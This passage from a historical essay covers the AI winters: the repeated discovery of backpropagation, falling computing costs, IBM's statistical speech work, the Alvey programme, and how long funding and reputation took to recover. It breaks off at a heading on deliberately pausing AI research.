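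The book probably mattered more afterwards, by discouraging anyone from starting again. Minsky later said, wrongly, that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan all worked on neural networks in the 1970s, mostly away from the main AI laboratories. At Edinburgh, David Willshaw and two colleagues, including Hinton's later supervisor Longuet-Higgins, published a network in 1969 that learned to associate pairs of patterns. According to the Royal Society, Longuet-Higgins also coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply to Lighthill, and neural network research later became part of that field.

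One technique survived in the telephone system. In 1959 Widrow and Marcian Hoff found a rule for training a single layer of a neural network, which changes each weight in proportion to the error in the output and the size of the input. After Widrow gave up on neural networks, he used the rule in antennas that adjusted themselves to suppress jamming. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on long-distance calls, and it later went into cheap modems. The rule was in daily use when neural network researchers wanted it again in the 1980s.

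### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation extends Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden units. Training examples give the correct values for the output but not for the hidden units, so the method has to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

It needs units that respond smoothly. An early unit jumped from 0 to 1 at its threshold. In the 1986 version, a unit with a total input of *x* gives an output of 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the output is *o*, the slope of this curve is *o*(1 − *o*), and it measures how much a small change in the input would alter the output. Training then goes as follows:

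1. Run an example through the network. Suppose the output unit gives 0.8 when the right answer is 0.
2. Multiply the output's error by the slope. The error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and the slope is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error signal is −0.128.
3. Pass the signal back along each connection, multiplied by its weight. A hidden unit with a weight of 2 to the output receives −0.256. If its own output was 0.6, its slope is 0.24, and its error signal is about −0.061. A hidden unit that feeds several output units adds up what it receives from all of them.
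4. Change each weight by the error signal at its far end, times the output at its near end, times a number that sets the speed of learning. If that number is 1, the weight of 2 falls by about 0.077. The weight from an input that is on to the hidden unit falls by about 0.061.
5. Repeat with the other examples, usually many times over.

The second step would fail with the old units. Their output is flat on either side of the jump, so the error signal would be zero and the network would learn nothing. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first important applications, told Olazaran that switching to smooth units looked like a very small change but made all the difference mathematically.

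### Several discoveries of one method

Rosenblatt came close to backpropagation in 1962 with a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that passed errors from the output towards the input. But the outputs of his units jumped between values instead of changing smoothly, and he had no theory of how well the procedure would work. Control engineers, who study how to steer machines and processes, had the mathematics. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a similar method in 1969, and Yann LeCun has suggested that one could credit Lev Pontryagin's work of the 1950s. Neither Bryson and Ho nor Pontryagin applied the method to neural networks.

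Paul Werbos did see the connection. As a doctoral student at Harvard in about 1971, he presented the idea to Minsky as a way around the conclusions of the 1969 book. Werbos remembered a brusque dismissal, and Minsky's account agrees on the main point. In an interview with Olazaran, Minsky brought up Werbos unprompted, called the idea "certainly trivial" and said he had not considered it practical. Werbos's thesis committee was doubtful too. In 1974 he finally used the method on a political science problem, forecasting nationalism, and mentioned neural networks only in passing. In 1981 he proposed a project on training neural networks and was turned down.

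David Parker and LeCun each published a version of backpropagation in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs, including a short article in Nature, and this time people took notice. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached them by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied it and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after they had published. Nobody can settle this now, but Parker and LeCun seem to have worked independently, so the method had at least two separate origins in the 1980s, and three if Werbos was wrong.

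### Lost, or cheap to recreate

The many discoveries of backpropagation within a few years suggest that it was easy to recreate. It applies the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course. Papert, who was a critic of neural network research and so not a neutral source, wrote in 1988 that researchers could have run the new demonstrations in 1970 "with ease", because the demonstrations needed so little computing.

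Widrow had a group, a strong motive and several years, and still didn't find backpropagation. The discoveries of the 1980s came after interest in networks had begun to return and some researchers had already adopted smooth units. Once researchers framed the problem the right way, several of them solved it quickly and at about the same time.

The main loss during the halt was that researchers stopped asking how to train neural networks with several layers. Haigh found in Communications of the ACM that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. In 1994 David Brée, a professor at Manchester, described them to Haigh as the "most recent" of AI's few successes, although Rosenblatt had built a neural network machine in the 1950s. Students who relied on the textbooks would not have known that training several layers was an unsolved problem. Minsky and Papert's book, however, did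 more than most to keep that problem in print.

Roughly twelve years passed between Werbos's 1974 thesis and the 1986 Nature article on backpropagation, a long time for a method that fits on one page and had already been written down. Neglect probably caused at most that much delay, since even if a few more researchers had believed in the method in 1974, they would still have had slow computers and little data.

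Backpropagation is a poor guide to how easily people could recreate other kinds of knowledge. One person can rediscover an equation, but rebuilding Freddy would have taken a team, a workshop and much trial and error. The example is also biased, because historians would overlook any good ideas from the 1960s that remain in old theses and technical reports and that nobody has thought of since.

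## What kept advancing during the slowdowns

Neural networks needed fast computers and large numbers of examples, and both came from outside the field. Chip companies made computers faster, and the US Postal Service and IBM's lawyers produced examples, all for their own purposes. Halted research can therefore resume from a better position than the one it left, because the things it depends on keep improving in the meantime.

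### What a dollar of computing bought

Engineers long measured a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Digital's VAX 11/780, which many AI groups bought in the early 1980s, scores 1 on the usual scale. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists speeds and prices for more than 400 computers. The table below shows three of them, along with a typical research workstation and an estimate for 2012. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

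| Year | Machine | Price | Speed in MIPS | Price per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | IBM 370/168 mainframe | $2,884,780 | 1.4 | $2.1 million |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | About $10,000 | About 1 | $10,000 |
| 1987 | Amdahl 5890-190E mainframe | $2,625,000 | 20.75 | $127,000 |
| 1998 | Dell personal computer | $3,799 | 623 | $6 |
| 2012 | Estimate from trend | – | – | Half a cent |

The workstation figures come from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The 2012 estimate uses data from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which gives about 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000 and about 630 in 2014. Assuming steady growth between those years, a dollar bought roughly 200 MIPS in 2012. The 2000 figure is equivalent to $5 per MIPS, so the 1999 price must have been close to the 1998 price of $6.

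A trend fitted to many machines is a safer guide to growth over each winter than a comparison of two. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, fitted one to 235 observations after adjusting for inflation. The price of computing fell by 36.3% a year from 1965 to 1975, 21.6% a year from 1975 to 1985, 74.3% a year from 1985 to 1995 and 60.8% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so a rate *r* that lasts *t* years multiplies the computing a dollar buys by *e*^(*rt*).

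- First winter, 1974 to 1980: one year at 0.363 and five at 0.216 add up to 1.443, and *e*^1.443 is about 4.2.
- Second winter, 1987 to 1999: eight years at 0.743 and four at 0.608 add up to 8.376, and *e*^8.376 is about 4,300.

If the second winter ended in 1995, as Senator's dating suggests, the factor is only about 380. Other sources give somewhat different figures. By Moravec's estimate, computing per dollar doubled every two years in the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, which makes three doublings (eightfold) in the first winter and eleven (about 2,000-fold) in the second. In McCallum's data, the computing per dollar of personal computers rose about 1,300-fold between 1985 and 1998. So computing became perhaps four to eight times cheaper during the first winter, and 1,000 to 4,000 times cheaper during the second if it lasted until 1999.

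Growth from 1999 to 2012 is less certain. AI Impacts estimates a long-run pace of tenfold every four years, which would give about 1,800-fold growth over the thirteen years. But on some measures it finds a slower pace from the late 2000s, tenfold every 10 to 16 years. If that slowdown began in 2008, total growth was only 300- to 450-fold. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, count new types of chip and cloud computing and find no slowdown before the mid-2010s, which favours the higher figure.

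### Moravec's long stall

The roboticist Hans Moravec argues that AI researchers did not get to use the gains from cheaper computing between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful in that period, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

AI laboratories kept buying cheaper machines. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts the typical price of a machine at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. This thousandfold fall cancelled out the gains in computing per dollar. The number of machines also grew greatly, so total spending may not have fallen as steeply. The growth in machines fits Haigh's account of a field that gained members throughout the 1970s.

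McCallum's figures support Moravec's stall for only about half of its thirty years. McCallum rates the PDP-1 of 1960 at 0.003 MIPS, while Moravec counts it among machines offering "a good fraction of a MIPS". Part of the difference arises because the formula behind McCallum's early ratings also includes memory and input-output speed. McCallum gives the PDP-1's addition time as 10 microseconds, or 100,000 additions a second, which would be about 0.1 MIPS. The PDP-10, the standard AI machine of the 1970s, went from 0.2 MIPS in 1968 to 0.6 in 1972 and 1.5 in 1975. AI machines therefore sped up at least fifteenfold from 1960 to 1975. Moravec is right about the years after that, since the VAX of 1979 and the Sun-3 of the mid-1980s were no faster than the best PDP-10.

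Even then, individual researchers were gaining computing power. Many people shared a PDP-10, while a Sun-3 workstation sat on one person's desk. If twenty people had been using a 1-MIPS machine at once, a workstation of the same speed gave each of them twenty times as much computing power. But a big program, the kind Moravec had in mind, ran no faster on the workstation than it had alone on the shared machine at night.

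The rise in computing power after 1990 is easy to confirm. By Moravec's figures, AI programs ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In McCallum's table, a $2,999 Dell offered 11 MIPS in 1991 and another at the same price offered 62 in 1993, so a laboratory with $3,000 could have moved to faster machines even sooner. Moravec admits that researchers stayed at 1 MIPS partly out of habit. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

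Funding cuts cannot have been the main cause of this stall, because it lasted through the boom of the 1980s. The stall ended in the middle of the second winter. By then AI machines cost only a few thousand dollars and could hardly get cheaper, so faster chips began to make programs faster. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same search would have taken nearly five years, and probably nobody would have started it.

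### IBM learns to take dictation

In the 1970s IBM was losing customers to makers of smaller computers and saw speech recognition as a possible new use for powerful mainframes. Most AI researchers who worked on language thought a program would need knowledge of the world to make progress. Their favourite example was a pair of sentences credited to Anthony Oettinger of Harvard: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." A program can distinguish the verb "flies" from the noun only if it has the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

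Fred Jelinek's group at IBM got around this problem by counting words. Suppose a speaker says "the two parties", and the sound alone slightly favours "to", giving it a score of 0.5 against 0.4 for "two". The program then looks at how often each word follows "the" in ordinary text. If "two" follows it once in 200 times and "to" once in 100,000, the combined scores are:

- "the two": 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002
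- "the to": 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005

"Two" scores 400 times higher, although the program doesn't represent the meaning of "party." These numbers are invented, and the real system, a hidden Markov model, compared whole sequences of possible words. Nobody had to write grammatical rules for it.

The method needed a huge amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was a collection of legal documents containing 100 million words, which the company had made machine-readable while defending itself against an antitrust suit.

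By 1984 a speech recognition system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, people could dictate to a home computer. Faster hardware explains only part of this improvement. If a night is ten hours and a sentence lasts five seconds, the 1984 program was about 7,200 times too slow for live dictation. A 1998 Dell was less than 60 times as fast as an IBM 3081 K mainframe from 1983, which ran at about 11 MIPS. Better methods would then account for the remaining factor of more than 100, unless the mainframe was also doing other work at night. Hardware progress contributed more by lowering the price, since the mainframe cost $4.3 million.

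Speech research also advanced elsewhere during the supposed winter. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words from any English speaker. Its word detectors had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. Around the same time, researchers who studied written language were replacing their hand-made rules with statistical methods like IBM's.

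### Machine translation after ALPAC

Machine translation lost its American funding earlier and more completely than the rest of AI. In 1964 the government set up ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists, including Oettinger, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee wanted to fund tools for human translators and basic research on language instead, but the report's lasting effect was to end most American support for machine translation.

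Work on machine translation continued where someone needed translations badly enough to accept poor ones. The US Air Force began using a rule-based system called Systran for Russian texts in 1970, and the European Commission acquired a version in 1976. A group in Montreal built a program that translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. The forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases, so they avoid most of the ambiguities that had made more ambitious projects fail. Researchers in Grenoble also continued their work.

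IBM's speech researchers revived work on machine translation in the late 1980s. They treated a French sentence much as they had treated recorded speech. Their program looked for an English sentence whose words often occurred together in English and had often matched the French words in past translations. Those translations came from the Canadian Parliament, which publishes its debates in both languages.

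About twenty years passed between the ALPAC report and this work, but the funding cut probably caused little of the delay. In 1966 there was no large machine-readable collection of matching texts, and a machine of about 1 MIPS cost more than $1 million. The researchers who lost their grants were mostly writing rules and might have continued. The cut probably did more harm to rule-based translation, which might have become useful sooner with steady support.

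### From digits to photographs

Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, started using neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s. The Postal Service wanted to sort letters automatically and provided images of ZIP codes. Backpropagation set the weights, but Yann LeCun also changed the network's design to a convolutional one, in which a small filter moves across the whole image to detect the same feature in every position. A filter of five by five pixels has 25 weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 20 by 20 image would need 400, and would have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each position.

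NCR put Bell Labs' neural networks into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, after field trials. Development had taken about ten years, most of them after the 1987 crash. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company that could fund such long work, also designed special chips for neural networks.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers reported in their 2012 paper that training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 graphics cards.

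Nvidia made these cards for video games. TechSpot's *GeForce GTX 580 in Detail* gives a list price of $499, and a specification sheet, *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), rates the card at 1,581 billion arithmetic operations a second. (AlexNet used a version with twice the standard memory.) At full speed, two cards would perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in five and a half days. If they managed a third of that, or 5 × 10^17, the 1998 Dell would have needed about 25 years to do the same work, with each instruction counted as one operation.

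ASCI Red, an American supercomputer of the late 1990s with 9,632 processors, could have trained AlexNet in two or three days if the program had run efficiently. McCallum lists it at $46 million and about 2,380 billion operations a second. But neural network researchers would not have been given access to it, and the photographs had not yet been collected and labelled. By 2012, three people could train AlexNet on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards.

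### Did progress jump?

If an overhang built up during the winters, progress should have jumped when money and interest returned. The closest thing to a test after the first winter is the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, which planned to run existing AI methods on faster machines and so in effect assumed that an overhang existed. This approach mostly failed, except in speech recognition, even though computing had become several times cheaper since 1974.

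Progress in the 1990s looks more like a jump. Moravec wrote in 1998 that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting", and pointed to machines that read text, recognised speech and drove across the country. But these advances came while attendance at AI conferences was still falling, so renewed interest cannot have caused them. They also came in steps as computers got faster. At about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-designed shape detectors. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

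Moravec chose these examples to support his argument, and they do not measure how much of the progress came from hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso complain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that evidence for the effects of computing power tends to be anecdotal or based on spending figures, and they assemble direct measurements for five fields, including chess and weather prediction.

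Chess is the best comparison because it never had a hardware winter. Computer makers liked the publicity and kept lending their best machines to chess programmers. According to Moravec, the top programs' rating rose steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That growth is about 23 doublings, so the rating rose about 80 points per doubling. Speed explains only part of this gain, because programmers also found better ways to search and score positions.

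That rate shows how a halt could produce a jump. Suppose chess programmers had stopped work for five years while computers doubled in speed every year. When they came back, their old program would have gained 400 points at once on a new machine. Without the halt, it would have gained the same 400 points at about 80 a year, plus any from the programmers' own improvements, so the halt would have left them behind where they could have been despite the jump.

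Neural networks made something like the jump one would expect from an overhang. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech. In Cade Metz's account, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, within months they matched a system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. AlexNet's margin three years later was just as striking. In both cases a neglected method overtook one that many more people had refined for years.

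The overhang behind AlexNet was probably only a few years old, though. Graphics cards became reasonably easy to program for general calculation around 2007, and the ImageNet collection appeared in 2009. Before then, a larger neural network community could have made steady progress, but it could not have trained AlexNet on affordable equipment. A larger community might also have collected the photographs and written the graphics code sooner, so neglect may have delayed the data and code as well as their use, but nobody can say by how much.

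The order of events also differs from that of an overhang after a pause, in which a burst of progress would follow the return of funding. A small group with modest funding produced the 2012 burst, and more money came afterward. Because no one had banned the research, researchers could try each new generation of hardware as soon as they could afford it. This left fewer ideas untried than a complete ban would have.

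Haigh argues that AI became more open to new methods when researchers lost faith in the dominant ones, so the halt may have helped in a way that cheaper chips could not. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which calculate how strongly each new observation should change a belief, spread quickly after his 1988 book and soon had a central place in the standard textbook. But the winter did not produce these methods, since Pearl had begun his work by the mid-1980s, during the boom, and Jelinek's group had started a decade before that.

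## What restarted funding and how long recovery took

After the Lighthill report, British AI went about ten years without a large new programme. For most of that time, nobody in government had a pressing reason to pay for one. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced in October 1981, gave them a reason, and ministers approved the Alvey programme eighteen months later.

### The Tokyo conference

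Japan's trade ministry launched its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo, with observers from fifteen countries. Engineers sorted earlier computers into four generations by their components, from valves to densely packed chips. The ministry wanted the fifth generation to work by logical inference instead of arithmetic, and to understand ordinary language. The project was based on logic programming, the approach behind Prolog.

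The Japanese presented this as academic research for the good of mankind, but foreign companies saw it as a bid for world leadership in computing, according to *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis based on interviews with sixty-one people. Britain's Department of Industry sent a team of six, including Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. The team came home convinced that the Japanese were serious.

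Some people in Britain already wanted a programme and needed an argument for it. Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski had been lobbying the research council for AI money and met two of its committee members in August 1981. In September the council's engineering board planned to cut microelectronics research by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of GEC, a large electronics company, chaired the council's information engineering committee. He and David Thomas, of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, decided that the best defence against the cut was to ask for a big national programme.

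In January 1982 Clarke chaired a workshop at Abingdon, which all six members of the Tokyo team attended. After four days the participants proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI, which they called Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems (IKBS), as the single focus. They set aside £30 million for research and another £30 million for demonstration systems.

The plan changed once companies joined in. At the end of January, directors of the main British electronics and software firms heard the team's report and asked for a formal inquiry. John Alvey of British Telecom led the inquiry committee, which had only one academic and several members from firms that made chips. The committee finished its report in September 1982 and asked for £352 million, including £26 million for AI, £90 million for chips and £25 million for chip design tools.

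The government accepted the programme on 28 April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). AI was one of four areas, alongside chips, software engineering and the "man-machine interface", which included speech and displays. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers thought companies would not commit properly on those terms and limited the public share to half (Hansard, 1984). Since universities would still get full funding, the government expected to pay about £200 million of the total.

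Martin Lam, a former civil servant who reassessed Lighthill's report in 1990, thought AI's comeback was "mainly" due to the Japanese project. Howe puts more weight on expert systems, whose practical successes had by then gradually undone the damage from Lighthill's report. Viscount Davignon, a European commissioner, had conceived Europe's ESPRIT programme in 1979, so governments were thinking about spending heavily on computing before the Tokyo conference. Britain would probably have had a computing programme in the early 1980s even without the Japanese project. But the Japanese built theirs around AI, which is probably why the British programme included it.

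### The American response

In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford led the campaign to treat the Fifth Generation as an economic threat. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Feigenbaum wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had spent his career on expert systems and co-founded three companies, so he was not a disinterested judge of the threat.

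DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and paid for chips and parallel supercomputers as well as AI. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, the industrial consortium behind Doug Lenat's Cyc, also formed in response to Japan, with government sponsorship.

American AI may not have shrunk in the 1970s, in which case much of the later funding was expansion rather than recovery. The clearest exception is speech research, which lost its DARPA programme, probably in 1976, and was funded again about seven years later under Strategic Computing.

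The Japanese project had this effect abroad without meeting its own goals. Lam writes that by the project's conference at the end of 1988, most of those goals were going to take far longer than planned, and some might be unattainable. Britain had already committed all of Alvey's money by then.

### The review of October 1982

While ministers considered the Alvey report, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the research council. Neither was an AI researcher, and Lighthill had listed both among the sources for his own survey. They recommended strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", according to Agar's notes.

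Kingman, the council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill that month. Lighthill replied on 17 November, taking credit for helping the department and blaming its earlier quarrels for the departures of Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins. He said the report had let the university rearrange things so that the main work went well while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie had just accepted early retirement. Lighthill also complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences". He thought brain research was already doing well enough and that British industry, which was not, would suffer as a result.

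Lighthill had a point about the quality of the work, since Edinburgh Prolog was developed in those years. But a department with four academic staff could not meet the coming demand. Needham saw this, although he had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier.

The review came too late to start the recovery. The Alvey committee had already reported, and researchers had held a planning meeting on IKBS in September. According to the introduction to the online *Lighthill 1973 Report*, the meeting's findings became the AI part of Alvey. At most, Needham's change of position may have reassured a council that had doubted the field for a decade.

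### How much of Alvey went to AI

AI received far less than the usual figure of £350 million. Keliher's provisional figures show total spending of £333 million by June 1987, of which IKBS received £51 million, or 15%. That was twice the share the Alvey committee had recommended. The government paid about £33 million of the £51 million, and industry was supposed to have paid the rest, but Keliher could not check the companies' contributions.

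About £17 million of the £33 million went on computer architecture, mainly designs for machines with many processors working at once. That leaves £16 million for expert systems, logic programming and other AI research. The man-machine programme spent another £14 million on speech and image recognition, which most researchers would count as AI. The government therefore spent between £16 million and £30 million on AI, or 8% to 15% of the £202 million it had put into Alvey by then.

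This was still a lot for such a small field. The research council's yearly grants for information technology as a whole tripled between 1981–82 and 1985–86, from £23.6 million to £71.5 million, while its grants for chemistry and biology fell slightly. Other research councils had to give up £37.5 million to help pay for Alvey. One of Keliher's interviewees recalled that research into new strains of raspberries was among the work cut.

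### Edinburgh grows again

Erik Arnold, a consultant who evaluated the IKBS programme, called it a big success in reviving British AI. He found that when the Japanese made their announcement, Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department that could do the work. *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), which summarises his report, does not name the department, but he presumably meant Edinburgh. That judgement is a little harsh on Imperial College and Sussex, since Imperial soon had eighteen IKBS projects and Sussex ten, compared with fourteen at Edinburgh.

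Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15, by Howe's account, though he gives no date for the higher figure. Across all of Alvey's areas, Edinburgh won £5.3 million, more than any other university. Its growth took several forms:

- In 1983 the department started a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, which for many years produced 40 to 50 graduates annually. Many of its 60 or so doctoral students came from this course.
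- Howe started the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute that July because companies were asking for more help than so small a department could give. Its turnover reached almost £1 million a year, and its main overseas clients included some in Japan.
- In 1984 the department helped to found a Centre for Speech Technology Research, with five years of Alvey money for work on continuous speech.
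- In 1987–88 it began a joint undergraduate degree in AI and computer science, and later added others with mathematics and psychology.

The growth outlasted Alvey. Edinburgh's computing departments shared the top grade in the national research assessments of 1989 and 1992, when the AI industry was in deep trouble. But 15 is far below Gregory's count of 60 in the 1960s, which was probably generous.

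Lam quotes an official estimate that academic AI gained 150 or 200 professional staff nationwide. He criticised this as an "accumulation of means" and asked what the staff had produced. That is a reasonable complaint about a programme meant to help industry, but a poor one about the recovery of research, which needed the people first.

### What limited the speed

Money was rarely the main limit. The officials who ran Alvey committed 90% of its £200 million within 21 months. Funding was disrupted once, in 1985, when a computer forecast suggested that the research council was about to overspend. The council held back grants, and joint projects with companies stalled. By the end of the year, it had spent far less than its budget.

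Finding people was much harder. The research council looked for someone to direct the IKBS programme, but prominent academics did not want to leave research for a management job. The council also could not match what candidates in America were earning. Thomas took the post temporarily and stayed almost three and a half years. A project between Cambridge University and a company called High Level Hardware collapsed after nine months because two assistants left.

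The shortage was worse in companies than in universities. In November 1984 Brian Oakley, Alvey's director, worried that industry was doing too little AI research to make a decent programme. By the following year's conference Thomas had received 158 applications for AI research grants and approved 72 of them. Almost half of all IKBS projects had no industrial partner. University researchers who had spent a decade short of money evidently had plenty of ideas ready, but few British firms had staff who could work with them.

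Alvey did little to train more people. The committee had proposed £20 million for education, but Keliher's breakdown of spending up to June 1987 lists no spending on education, although other public funds did support some courses. One scheme sent company employees to Imperial College or Michie's Turing Institute to learn AI for six months. By May 1987 it had trained 36 people, fewer than Edinburgh's master's course produced each year.

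In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) looks back on seven years spent evaluating the Alvey programme. He says that problems recruiting and keeping staff hindered progress, and that the programme neglected the supply of trained people, among other things.

Returning emigrants helped a little, and research jobs seem to have attracted people whom the director's post could not. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* says the programme won praise for luring top scientists back to Britain, and one of Keliher's sources mentioned several very good people in image research who had returned from the United States. Neither source gives the total number who returned.

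Equipment problems held up some projects, partly because of the programme's own rules. One team had to use a British computer; somebody compared it to a Trabant and the American alternative to a Ferrari. The problem was more serious for a £7.5 million project to build a word processor that took dictation. Plessey, an electronics company, led the project, with Edinburgh among its partners. By the spring of 1986 they had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and were aiming for more than 20,000 by 1989. Plessey withdrew in 1987, blaming its own weak marketing, trouble raising money in the City of London and the lack of a powerful enough computer.

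Faster computers might have saved that project. But for AI in general, the main limit was a shortage of trained people, especially those who could apply the research inside a company.

### Why Britain's recovery faded

Alvey was set to run for five years and had no agreed successor. Another committee, led by the industrialist Austin Bide, recommended a follow-up in November 1986, but the government was slow to respond. Almost a year later, Alvey's staff still did not know what would happen to them.

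Georghiou thinks the general lack of commercial follow-up contributed to a second British winter, less obvious than the one after the Lighthill report. Some public funding continued. Tech Monitor describes a £13 million programme of eight projects, running to the end of 1996, to help British industry use AI techniques. That was about a quarter of what IKBS had spent, even before allowing for inflation.

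In 2018 Georghiou could still call Alvey the largest British programme of its kind. Its £350 million was worth about £940 million by then.

### The second recovery

Money, attention and respect returned at different times after the second winter, and no single event like the Tokyo conference ended it. The recovery mostly followed results, whereas in 1983 governments had funded research in the hope of getting results later.

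Some of the earliest results were ordinary products. According to Communications of the ACM, millions of robotic vacuum cleaners were in use by the early 2000s. They were made by iRobot, which Rodney Brooks of MIT had founded with his students. Sony began selling robot dogs as pets in 1999, and universities bought them and programmed them to play football. Apple put speech recognition on its phones in 2011. Customers didn't have to believe in AI to buy these products, so the businesses could grow while the field's name was still out of favour.

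Researchers had also split into separate specialties. Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained of a "retreat into specialized subproblems". By the early 2010s, when attendance at AI conferences regained its 1986 level, about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots and computer vision had replaced the two general ones that had dominated. This closely resembles the break-up Lighthill had predicted. In 1986 he had already told an interviewer that AI was developing "very much as I forecast". He did not foresee that neural networks would later reunite many of these subjects.

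The main centres of the neural network revival were Toronto, New York University, Montreal and Lugano in Switzerland. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had dominated symbolic AI and lost the most money and prestige, did not lead it. Expert systems had no comparable revival. Large investments came after neural networks had beaten established methods, most famously with AlexNet in 2012.

The recovery of AI's reputation is harder to date. Haigh points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Judea Pearl won it in 2011. But the previous gap, from 1975 to 1994, was longer and covered the whole boom of the 1980s, so the award is a slow and erratic guide to how people regarded AI at the time.

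What companies called their products may be a better measure of recovery. IBM avoided the label "artificial intelligence" for its speech research in the 1970s. In 2011, it used that label to promote Watson, which beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM's marketing staff must have thought the label would help.

### Recovery times compared

| Measure | Where | Fell | Recovered | Time taken | How sure |
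|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Britain | 1973 | 1983 | About 10 years | Good on the return; no grant totals for the 1970s |
| DARPA money for speech research | United States | 1976 | 1983 | About 7 years | Fair; some accounts put the end of the old programme in 1974 |
| Academic staff | Edinburgh's AI department | 4 left by 1979 | 15 at some point after 1983 | At least 4 years | Good on the growth; unclear whether it regained its old size |
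| Public programme on Alvey's scale | Britain | 1988 | Not by 2018 | Over 30 years | Fair; AI was only a small part of Alvey |
| Private investment | Mainly United States | 1987 | After 2012 | About 25 years | Fair on dates; no totals |
| Conference attendance | International, mostly American | 1986 | Early 2010s | About 25 years | Fair; estimates fill some gaps |
| Reputation, by printed mentions | English-language publications | Late 1980s | After 2010 | Over 20 years | Good on the fall, vague on the return |
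| Reputation among officials | Britain | 1973 | Early 1980s, under the name IKBS | About 10 years | Weak; rests on recollections |
| Expert systems as the leading approach | United States and Britain | Late 1980s | Never | – | Good |
| Funding and publications | South Korea | No fall in the late 1980s | – | – | Fair; the counts are broad |

Most of the ten years it took for British public money to return passed before the scare caused by the Tokyo conference. After the conference, getting a budget through a government that disliked industrial subsidies took eighteen months, and starting the programme took about two more. An earlier scare might have brought the money back in 1977, and without any scare British AI might have waited much longer. Ten years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a recovery has to take.

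Rivalry between countries could restore government funding quickly because a few ministers and officials controlled the budget. But corporate hiring of AI researchers and the field's public credibility depended on thousands of separate decisions, and after 1987 they took two decades or more to recover.

The renewed funding also went to somewhat different work. Lam observes that IKBS fits well into the kind of practical automation that Lighthill had approved of. Edinburgh's robotics group, whose field Lighthill had criticised most, received funding again in the 1980s, and this time it worked with companies on factory assembly, unmanned vehicles and machine vision.

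## What the winters suggest about resuming after a deliberate pause

AI research took from about seven years to more than twenty-five to recover from past halts, none of which were planned. People who now want to slow AI down are debating a halt that companies or governments would choose, and whether those companies or governments could end it when they wanted to.

### The debate in late 2026

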